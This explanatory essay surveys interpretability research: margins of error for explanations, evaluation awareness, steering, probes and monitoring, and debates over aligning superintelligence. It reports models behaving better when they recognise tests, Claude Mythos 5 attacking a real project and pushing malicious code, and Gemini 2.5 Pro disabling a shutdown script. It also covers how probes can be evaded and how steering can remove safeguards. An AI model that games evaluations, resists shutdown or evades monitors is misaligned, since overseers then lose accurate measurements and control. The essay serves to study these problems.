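Méloux and colleagues want researchers to present an explanation of a network as pollsters present an estimate of public opinion, with a margin of error. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they are considering, and how they will measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

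where the average covers all the questions and D measures how far apart two answers are. The questions can include interventions, such as what the network will output if someone sets a certain neuron to zero. If D is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, an explanation that gets 90 out of 100 questions right has an error of 0.1.

Researchers can repeat the analysis with different data and settings to see how much the result varies, and report any rival explanation that does about as well. If one circuit has an error of 0.10, another has 0.12, and repeated runs differ by 0.05, the difference between the circuits is too small to show which is better. Most of this takes little compute, even for large models, because researchers can reuse recorded activations without retraining.

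Some researchers think the failures come from particular methods and that better methods will remove them. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Their proposal does not apply to exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. It also leaves researchers free to choose questions that favour their explanation, although readers would at least be able to see the choice. The proposal is a sensible minimum standard for anyone who claims to have found a mechanism.

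### When several explanations fit equally well

Even unlimited data may not settle which explanation is correct. Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when different answers fit all the available evidence equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for non-identifiability in networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

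Researchers trained a network to calculate XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to calculate XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the right answer for every input, so nobody can tell from the answers which one a network uses.

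Looking inside the network did not single out one explanation of how it worked. The network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. When they compared networks of different sizes, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one explanation of this kind.

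These totals overstate the number of different ideas, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Networks that had to learn several functions at once also had fewer explanations, which is encouraging because language models have to do many things with the same neurons. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

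Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations of a network may be harmless if people need only prediction and control and each explanation provides both. But explanations that predict the same normal behaviour can still predict different results when someone changes the network.

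*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. A network copies its input into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Three explanations predict:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

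All three explanations predict normal behaviour correctly. Preferring the simplest would lead researchers to one of the two wrong ones, with no basis for choosing between them. If an output of 1 meant a harmful action, a developer who believed that only A mattered would switch off A, and B would still cause the harmful action. The model organism that recommended chocolate for soup also seemed to have its fault in two places.

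Researchers can identify the correct explanation by forcing each neuron to 1 in turn, which is easy with only two neurons. In a large model, a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

### A subject that recognises the experiment

The methods so far rely on a network working the same way whether or not someone is studying it. Unlike an electron, a language model may work differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Any rule that researchers infer from tests may therefore hold only when the model recognises a test.

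In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without such programming or any intention to deceive, because its training text may include descriptions of AI tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that this knowledge may make models behave more safely in tests, even if they never mention being tested.

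Awareness of being tested has become very common in some evaluations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

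The 96% figure does not show how often awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to that in its own audit of Mythos 5.2, where an investigator used tools for reading the model's internals and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had influenced a definite choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the judge found such influence in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The complaint is reasonable, because nobody can correct a test result without knowing both.

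Evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models covertly misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites less clear results. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models, and Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

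*SayDo* (November 2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, shows how hard it can be to interpret a simple comparison. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. Awareness of a possible test may have made the model more careful, or the most obvious hazards may also look most like tests, and the model might have refused those anyway. In one case, a model wrote that the scene was a simulated evaluation and that it should perhaps refuse a request to pour something, but then poured it.

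An invented example shows what this can do to a test result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 20% when it does not. It suspects a test in 96% of the developer's trials but in only 5% of real conversations. Its rates of misbehaviour are

in tests: 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 19%

The developer has correctly measured how the model behaves in tests but is still wrong by a factor of ten about how it behaves in use. More trials of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The developer could look only at the 4% of trials in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, but those may be unusual in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

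If the model suspected a test in 96% of real conversations too, the test result would be about right. Developers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory. They could also aim for what cheema calls evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to "behave as if the consequences may be real", but developers can't easily check whether Claude does so with a test it may recognise.

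A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones, because a model that behaves well under suspicion may behave worse elsewhere. Misconduct is harder to dismiss, since Mythos 5 wrote that its target was simulated when it was attacking a real person's project. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

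Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models did better in the malicious-code scenarios because of their training or because they recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of the company's safety argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

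### Five checks for a finding

Suppose a researcher trains a probe that distinguishes a model's true statements from its false ones 90% of the time. Before anyone relies on it, the researcher should train the same kind of probe on networks with random weights. If those probes reach 88%, nearly all of the original probe's accuracy comes from the wording of the statements.

The probe should also predict cases that weren't used to build it, and the researcher should record the predictions in advance. Holding back a tenth of the original statements makes for a weak test, because they share the topics and style of the rest. Statements in other languages would be a harder test, and so would deliberate lies if the original falsehoods were all honest mistakes. The most useful cases come from ordinary use, where the input is less likely to contain signs of a test that could change the model's behaviour.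 Independent researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way, by measuring exhaust on the road instead of in the laboratory.

A probe can make accurate predictions from information that the rest of the network never uses, so accurate prediction is not enough for control. The researcher should change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's statements become more or less truthful. If they don't, the probe may still be useful as an alarm, but the activations may be a by-product, like the rhythms in the microprocessor. Even if truthfulness does change, the researcher still has to look for other ways the model could produce the same behaviour.

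Other researchers should then try to replicate the result on different models, including versions of the original model retrained from new random weights. A failure would show where the rule stops applying, as the failure of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 may have done. It would not prove the original finding false, since a mechanism can exist in only one model.

The remaining check is to test the method on a case where the answer is already known, as Jonas and Kording did with the chip. The researcher could train one model to lie about a chosen subject and compare it with a similar model that does not. The probe should detect lies in the first and rarely flag the second. Jonas and Kording ask how anyone could expect a method to work on a brain if it fails on a simple processor, and the same question applies to methods for AI. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because planted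 faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

Researchers have begun to use planted faults to study evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that signals awareness by adding type hints, which are optional notes in program code. When the model adds the hints but does not mention a test in its reasoning, researchers have a case of unspoken awareness and can check whether their other methods detect it.

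## Can findings about a model's internals be used to steer and monitor it?

Developers can use findings about a model's internals to steer it, by changing some of its activations to alter its behaviour, and to monitor it, by reading the activations to catch bad behaviour as it happens. Both methods work well enough to be useful, even on models that nobody fully understands. But a written instruction often changes behaviour better than steering does, and when misbehaviour is rare, most of a monitor's alarms are false.

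### Steering step by step

The simplest form of steering needs only examples that differ in one respect:

1. Collect two sets of prompts, such as messages telling the model that it is in a test and messages telling it that it is talking to a real user.
2. Run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, and average them within each set.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v.
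4. While the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer.
5. Try several multiples, and measure both the intended change and the side effects.

The fourth step is

h' = h + cv

where a positive c pushes the model towards the first kind of prompt and a negative c pushes it away.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for the test messages and (1, 2) for the real-user messages. Then v is (2, −1). A new prompt produces the activations (2.5, 1.5). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results shows how far these activations lie in the direction of v: 2.5 × 2 + 1.5 × (−1) = 3.5. The same calculation gives 5 for the average test message and 0 for the average real-user message, so the model seems to be treating the new prompt as a test. With c = −0.5, the activations become (1.5, 2) and the result falls to 1, close to the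 real-user average. With c = −1, it falls to −1.5, below both averages. Later layers may then receive values that ordinary text seldom produces, which is one source of side effects.

Steering can strongly affect a single behaviour. In the November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to a refusal-related feature that kept parts of the model from attending to the correct answer. Steering against that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

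These preliminary results come from one model and one type of question, but they show fine control over a behaviour whose mechanism the researchers had partly worked out. They also show that steering can remove a safeguard, which anyone with a model's weights can try.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, a team led by Runjin Chen applied steering to character traits, using "persona vectors." A developer describes a trait in ordinary language, and an automated procedure produces some answers that show the trait and some that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as a counterpart to training a model's character through examples.

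A developer can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that further training has accidentally introduced, without retraining the model. The developer can also track how far the activations lie in the vector's direction, without changing them, as a sign that the trait is emerging. Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and found that they could adjust several traits at once by combining the vectors.

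The method captures everything that differs between the two groups of answers, which may include more than the trait. If the flattering answers in the examples are also longer, subtracting the vector may make the model's answers shorter as well as less flattering. Developers therefore have to check for changes in behaviour that seem unrelated to the trait.

### Steering compared with simply asking

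A developer who wants a model to behave differently can also just tell it to. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with steering and other methods on two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tried to make the models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions.

Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the original instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was

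score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method that fills every answer with bridges but ignores the question scores 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a passage of text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Some passages used a related word in a different sense, to make the task harder. These are the average results for the main methods:

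| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| A direction trained both to detect and to steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was the most effective way to steer the model. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, did poorly at both steering and monitoring. With every steering method, steering more strongly made the model follow its instructions less well.

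The probe's direction was among the best for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model produce it. As with the chatbot's formal tone, a feature that helps detect something may be of little use for causing it. Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's high score does not show that it picked up much more than vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor feature labels were part of the problem for sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active mainly in posts with a particular tag. Features labelled this way from several of the site's forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had.

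This is an improvement, but LoRA had scored only about 0.6 out of 2 on that model, and prompting about 1.07. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, so they showed that some features are good controls, but not that developers can find one for any concept. They call steering "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in commercial products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature has the right label.

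Researchers may not need to train anything to get a steering direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took directions from single neurons, each of which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's calculation whenever it is active. In the open models they tested, these directions steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

AxBench favours prompting in one respect, because companies train models to follow instructions and its tasks, such as mentioning a bridge, were ones the models would readily do. Steering is more useful when an instruction would defeat its own purpose. For example, telling a model that there is no test does little to stop it from treating the situation as a test, since a tester might say that anyway.

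### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smith, Nanda and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

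Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a direction representing the model's awareness of being evaluated. When they subtracted it during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called the methods "incredibly stupid" but the result impactful.

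The experiment showed that Anthropic could not rely on the 0% result. With the same weights and tests, the model misbehaved when the researchers changed its activations. This is stronger evidence than the *SayDo* robot benchmark's comparison of runs that did and did not mention a test.

The 8% is harder to interpret. It comes from alignment tests, which are designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Most conversations are not, so the figure isn't the rate in ordinary use. It may also be too low even for these tests, since Smith and colleagues write that the steering only partly solved the problem.

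The figure could also be too high, because subtracting a direction might damage the model's judgement and make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Smith and colleagues say a core difficulty of such work is telling this damage apart from the effect of removing test recognition. One way to check is to subtract random directions of the same size. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the cause is probably damage. Even if it doesn't, a direction made from one pair of prompts may reflect other differences between them, such as whether the model thinks a person is present. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the model's perfect score depended on something in that direction, most likely its recognition of the tests, but not that the true rate was 8%.

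### Monitoring with probes

In the two-activation example, the reading in the direction of v was 5 for the average test message and 0 for the average real-user message. A developer who only wanted to know whether the model suspected a test could set the dividing line at 2.5 and flag any prompt above it. This is already a probe. More often, researchers train one on labelled examples to find the weights w and the number b in

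score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and convert the score into a probability.

Probes need little computation because the model has already calculated the activations they use. For a layer with 4,000 activations, a probe needs about 4,000 multiplications for each token, while a large model needs billions. Probes can also learn from little data. AxBench trained each probe on 144 examples.

Training a probe requires labelled examples, but single neurons can be used without them. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer could use a neuron to watch for a new kind of misuse until there is enough data to train a probe.

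### One correct alarm in 106

As with the descriptions of rarely active neurons, even a very good probe gives mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a probe catches 95% of a model's bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of its good ones, and that one answer in 10,000 is bad. For a million answers, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
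| Good answers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct. A company that suspended a user's account after every flag would punish about 105 innocent people for each guilty one.

Such a probe is still useful for choosing which answers to review. A flagged answer is 94 times as likely to be bad as an average one, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged answers finds 95 of the 100 bad ones by reading about 1% of the total. The company could also run a slower, more expensive check on the flagged answers. If the second check has the same error rates as the probe and makes its mistakes independently, about 190 flags remain, 90 of them correct. But if both checks react to the same misleading words, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

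The company can also track the total number of flags. If bad answers became ten times as common, flags would rise from 10,094 to about 10,940 per million, far more than chance would explain. But the total would rise by about the same amount if the false-alarm rate went from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because users had started asking about a new subject. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged answers to find out which had happened.

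The error rates are measured on labelled examples and may be higher for bad answers unlike them. Smith and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking "I should lie now". It would get a top score on a benchmark made of such cases but miss real strategic deception. Developers could also spoil a good probe by training the model until the probe stopped flagging it, since the model might learn to continue the flagged behaviour in a way the probe could not detect.

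### Finding problems nobody was looking for

Probes and steering vectors require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders have their best record when researchers haven't decided this. Nanda says they are "pretty great" for generating hypotheses about unexplained behaviour, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. For example, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they have information about a person or thing, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

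A newer tool for the same purpose describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry useful information.

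Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model took a situation for a test without saying so. But training rewards the descriptions only for helping the second copy, not directly for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the audit findings with other methods. A written description is best treated as a lead to follow up, especially because a fluent sentence is easier to believe than a list of numbers.

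Examining a model's internals can also show that another method of control has not worked the way developers think. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge through further training. Shone and Dunlap took models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity and compared their neurons before and after that training. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, though a developer who looked only at the models' low test scores would have thought the facts were gone.

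### Why Google DeepMind's team changed its aim

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to describe any activation in an understandable way. They measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. The accuracy improved, but Smith and colleagues write that they did not know how accurate an autoencoder had to be, or what a given error implied about its usefulness.

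The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. The researchers had expected a probe built from a few understandable features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it generally did not. Autoencoders also performed disappointingly at removing knowledge from models. In March 2025, the team published its negative results and made this research a lower priority.

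By July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, Nanda thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they also used other safety techniques. In December, Nanda's team announced that full reverse-engineering was no longer its main aim.

Smith and colleagues give several technical reasons. Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Ablations are hard to interpret because other parts of the network may compensate. Current models also work through long chains of reasoning and use software tools, so an explanation of how a model chose one word covers very little of what it did.

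The team now tests its methods on "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal researchers cannot yet test. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, a proxy task is to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model that has it. Smith and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

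For example, they investigated a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and learned that requesting the next one would lead to its being shut down before it had finished. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when the researchers had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like an attempt at self-preservation.

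The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. They did not need access to its internals. The model's compliance is good evidence that the conflict caused the earlier behaviour, but it does not show how the model would behave if it had a stronger reason to avoid shutdown.

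### Anthropic's change of aim

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to explain whole networks by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also continued some basic research, including studies of model cognition that do not start from the smallest parts.

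DeepMind's team had stressed its disappointment with the older approach, while Lindsey puts more weight on new demands. Models have attacked real people's systems and tried to hide actions they were not supposed to take. The company needs to find out why, which often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. It also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and predict how training will affect future models.

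Another reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers who read only what a model writes will miss more, and they will depend more on tools that read its activations. This also weakens DeepMind's advice to start with written reasoning. That approach worked well for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it may reveal less about newer models.

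The two teams also work somewhat differently. DeepMind's team advises researchers who are following their curiosity to stop after about two weeks and look for a measurable task to confirm they have found something. According to Smith and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to explore an interesting behaviour freely and finds such tasks more useful as a final check than as a guide.

### The reply from those who want fuller understanding

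Some critics think that measurable tasks will drive out the research they are meant to improve. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that studying internals takes extra work, yet methods that do it are judged by the same scores as methods that don't. Projects then survive by scoring well, whether or not they explain anything. The post objects to natural language autoencoders on similar grounds, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the descriptions may include thoughts the model never had.

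A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected to judging research by its expected payoff within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. The commenter also thought much of the field had stopped seeking a fundamental understanding of intelligence. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that many people believe such improvements can greatly reduce the risks from AI.

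Smith and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and say their team disagrees about how much of it to do. They want part of the field to continue it, but think it already attracts too many researchers because many people enjoy it. Newton and Darwin are also unrepresentative examples, since we seldom hear about people whose open-ended research led nowhere.

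The two sides disagree less than it may seem. A measurable task can test understanding directly, as when one group of researchers hides a goal in a model and another group has to find it. Smith and colleagues say they would welcome a complicated method from full reverse-engineering if it did better on such tasks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, written partly in reply to DeepMind's post and to Leo Gao's defence of the more ambitious aim, argues that each side has noticed something important and missed something else. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to stay close to models' behaviour and data.

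The Sonnet 4.5 test is good evidence for both sides. A method that took little effort and almost no theory gave Anthropic a warning it badly needed. But researchers did not know exactly what the direction represented, so they could not predict whether the method would work on the next model. If it failed, that model would keep recognising the tests and behaving well in them, and the low rate of misbehaviour would look like success. Researchers could try the steering on a planted fault first, but they would still have to assume that the model's own faults respond the same way. People who want fuller understanding hope to replace that assumption with an account of how the model recognises a test, though they have not yet produced one for a model of this size.

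## Is partial understanding enough for systems more capable than today's?

The methods described so far come from work on models whose mistakes people can mostly recognise and repair. Nobody knows how well these methods will work on a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, or on the systems that come shortly before one. People who disagree about this often have different systems in mind. Those who expect partial understanding to fail mostly mean superintelligence, where they think a single failure could be final, while those who think it can be enough mostly mean the earlier systems and hope for lower risk rather than a guarantee.

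### Soares's three obstacles

Nate Soares writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that AI research was once an attempt to understand minds. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says the early researchers failed and most of their successors stopped trying because training bigger networks produced better systems. He thinks that without a science of artificial minds, people have little chance of aligning a superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue what they want.

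Soares's first obstacle is that research on how to direct an AI also helps people make it more capable. He expects the inside of a model to be a mess of coincidences and hacks. Anyone who untangled it to find the model's goals would also see where the model was inefficient, and he guesses the inefficiencies would be easier to spot. Somebody would then use those discoveries to build a stronger model before anyone had learned to direct the current one.

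The second obstacle is that officials cannot tell real solutions from false ones. Soares imagines one company reporting how rarely its AI says bad words, another reporting that its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third promising to have AIs watch each other. If several teams had competing theories that had passed hard tests, such as predicting a model's odd failures before anyone had seen them, regulators could at least follow the scientific consensus. Regulators with only promises and hunches to go on will find it hard to keep refusing permission, especially to companies with money and status.

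The third is that a theory of how AIs think would have to work on the first attempt that matters. Soares compares this to testing a future dictator, Bob, by putting him in charge of a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can remove him, but that is little evidence of what he will do once he commands an army. Likewise, an AI that could seize power would be in a situation it had never met in training, and only a theory could predict its behaviour there from its behaviour in the laboratory.

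Even an excellent theory can fail outside the range where people have tested it. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions in many settings, but it breaks down near the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Soares allows that a modest task may stay within a theory's limits, as when engineers use Newton's laws to put a satellite into orbit. A commenter on his essay replied that satellite navigation already needs Einstein's corrections, without which the calculated positions would drift by up to 10 kilometres a day. Newton's laws can therefore be accurate enough to launch a satellite but not to navigate by it. Engineers knew about Einstein's corrections before they built the system, but AI developers have no deeper theory they can use to work out where their present rules stop applying.

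The first obstacle looks weaker than the other two. Another commenter pointed out that the Wright brothers worked on better aircraft before they solved steering. They built a series of gliders, discovered that much of the published aerodynamic data was wrong, and collected their own. They solved control once they had a glider good enough to practise on. It also seems possible to improve a model's behaviour without learning how to make it more capable. For example, the automated researchers that found fixes for ten known failures were trying to preserve the model's other abilities, not improve them. Soares could reply that such fixes are superficial, and that a deeper understanding would be more useful to people who want stronger models.

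### Whether a craft can become a science in time

One reader objected that any definition of science broad enough to include chemistry must also include AI research, even if its subject is untidy. A defender of Soares replied that the complaint was about researchers' inability to predict or explain what particular networks do, not about untidiness. In the defender's view, this inability makes the field more like ancient cooking and medicine than modern chemistry.

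This comparison can also be hopeful, because cooks, healers and alchemists collected facts that later became part of real sciences. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* suggests that a single change, obvious only afterwards, can make a once futile kind of work productive. But its author admits they don't know whether that change has happened.

Soares's own answer, posted under the essay by someone who had spoken to him, is that researchers have some understanding of networks but lack the kind that matters. Suppose people who had never heard of programming studied the ones and zeros in a computer's memory. They might correctly notice that some regions fill and empty in a regular way, and still not know what the program was for. Soares thinks people who really understood a trained network could predict its abilities and weaknesses, or use what they had learned from it to write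 a better program by hand. He made a similar complaint in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Chapter 11 is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the book's online resources.

Researchers have met this standard in small cases, such as the hand-built curve circuit and the labels that misled CLIP, but they have nothing comparable for the abilities of a new leading model. The history of chemistry gives some reason to expect a science of AI eventually, but alchemists had centuries to develop chemistry, and their mistakes mostly harmed themselves.

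The case for catastrophe also has gaps. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory and parables instead of evidence. The three are also defending their own work on AI, which critics have told them will destroy the world. According to a review in Lawfare, the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on questions it does not settle, including how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Partial understanding could matter most in that earlier period.

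### Complex systems and lost exceptions

Some people who doubt that researchers can explain large models from their parts are still optimistic about controlling them. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) compares a model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. A model's decisions may also have too many small influences for any short account of them to be accurate.

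Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that leading models are too large for a short explanation to cover everything they do. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model would presumably have been enough. They expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases, where the dangers often are. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, that handled one task. Those parts did the task less well when the researchers changed its format slightly.

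Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to look for patterns across many neurons and use them to adjust traits such as honesty. They say they have already made models more honest and harder to trick this way, and that safety does not depend on explaining a model's mechanisms. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues for a similar view from computational irreducibility, the idea Wolfram relies on. The paper argues that coarse descriptions have a realistic chance of predicting behaviour in new situations, though only in limited respects.

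Later evidence partly supports them. The direction that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's dependence on recognising tests came from one pair of prompts, without any explanation of the circuits involved. But their argument about compression also applies to the methods they prefer. A direction that represents honesty is a very short description of something complicated, so it will have exceptions, and developers won't find them simply by working at a higher level. Developers also don't need to summarise the whole model, because one dangerous behaviour could have a short explanation even if the rest of the model does not.

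### Why good behaviour may not carry over

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. When a model misbehaves today, a person can usually read the record, see what went wrong and correct it. Once models do things too complicated for people to judge, developers will no longer have the reliable answers they need to make such corrections.

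Hubinger also expects stronger models to learn different characters. A weak model that tries to act like a superintelligent AI does it badly, so training discourages the attempt. A stronger model can do it well enough for training to reward it. Some characters it could play would be hostile, and they might hide their hostility much better than models that commit blackmail like science fiction villains.

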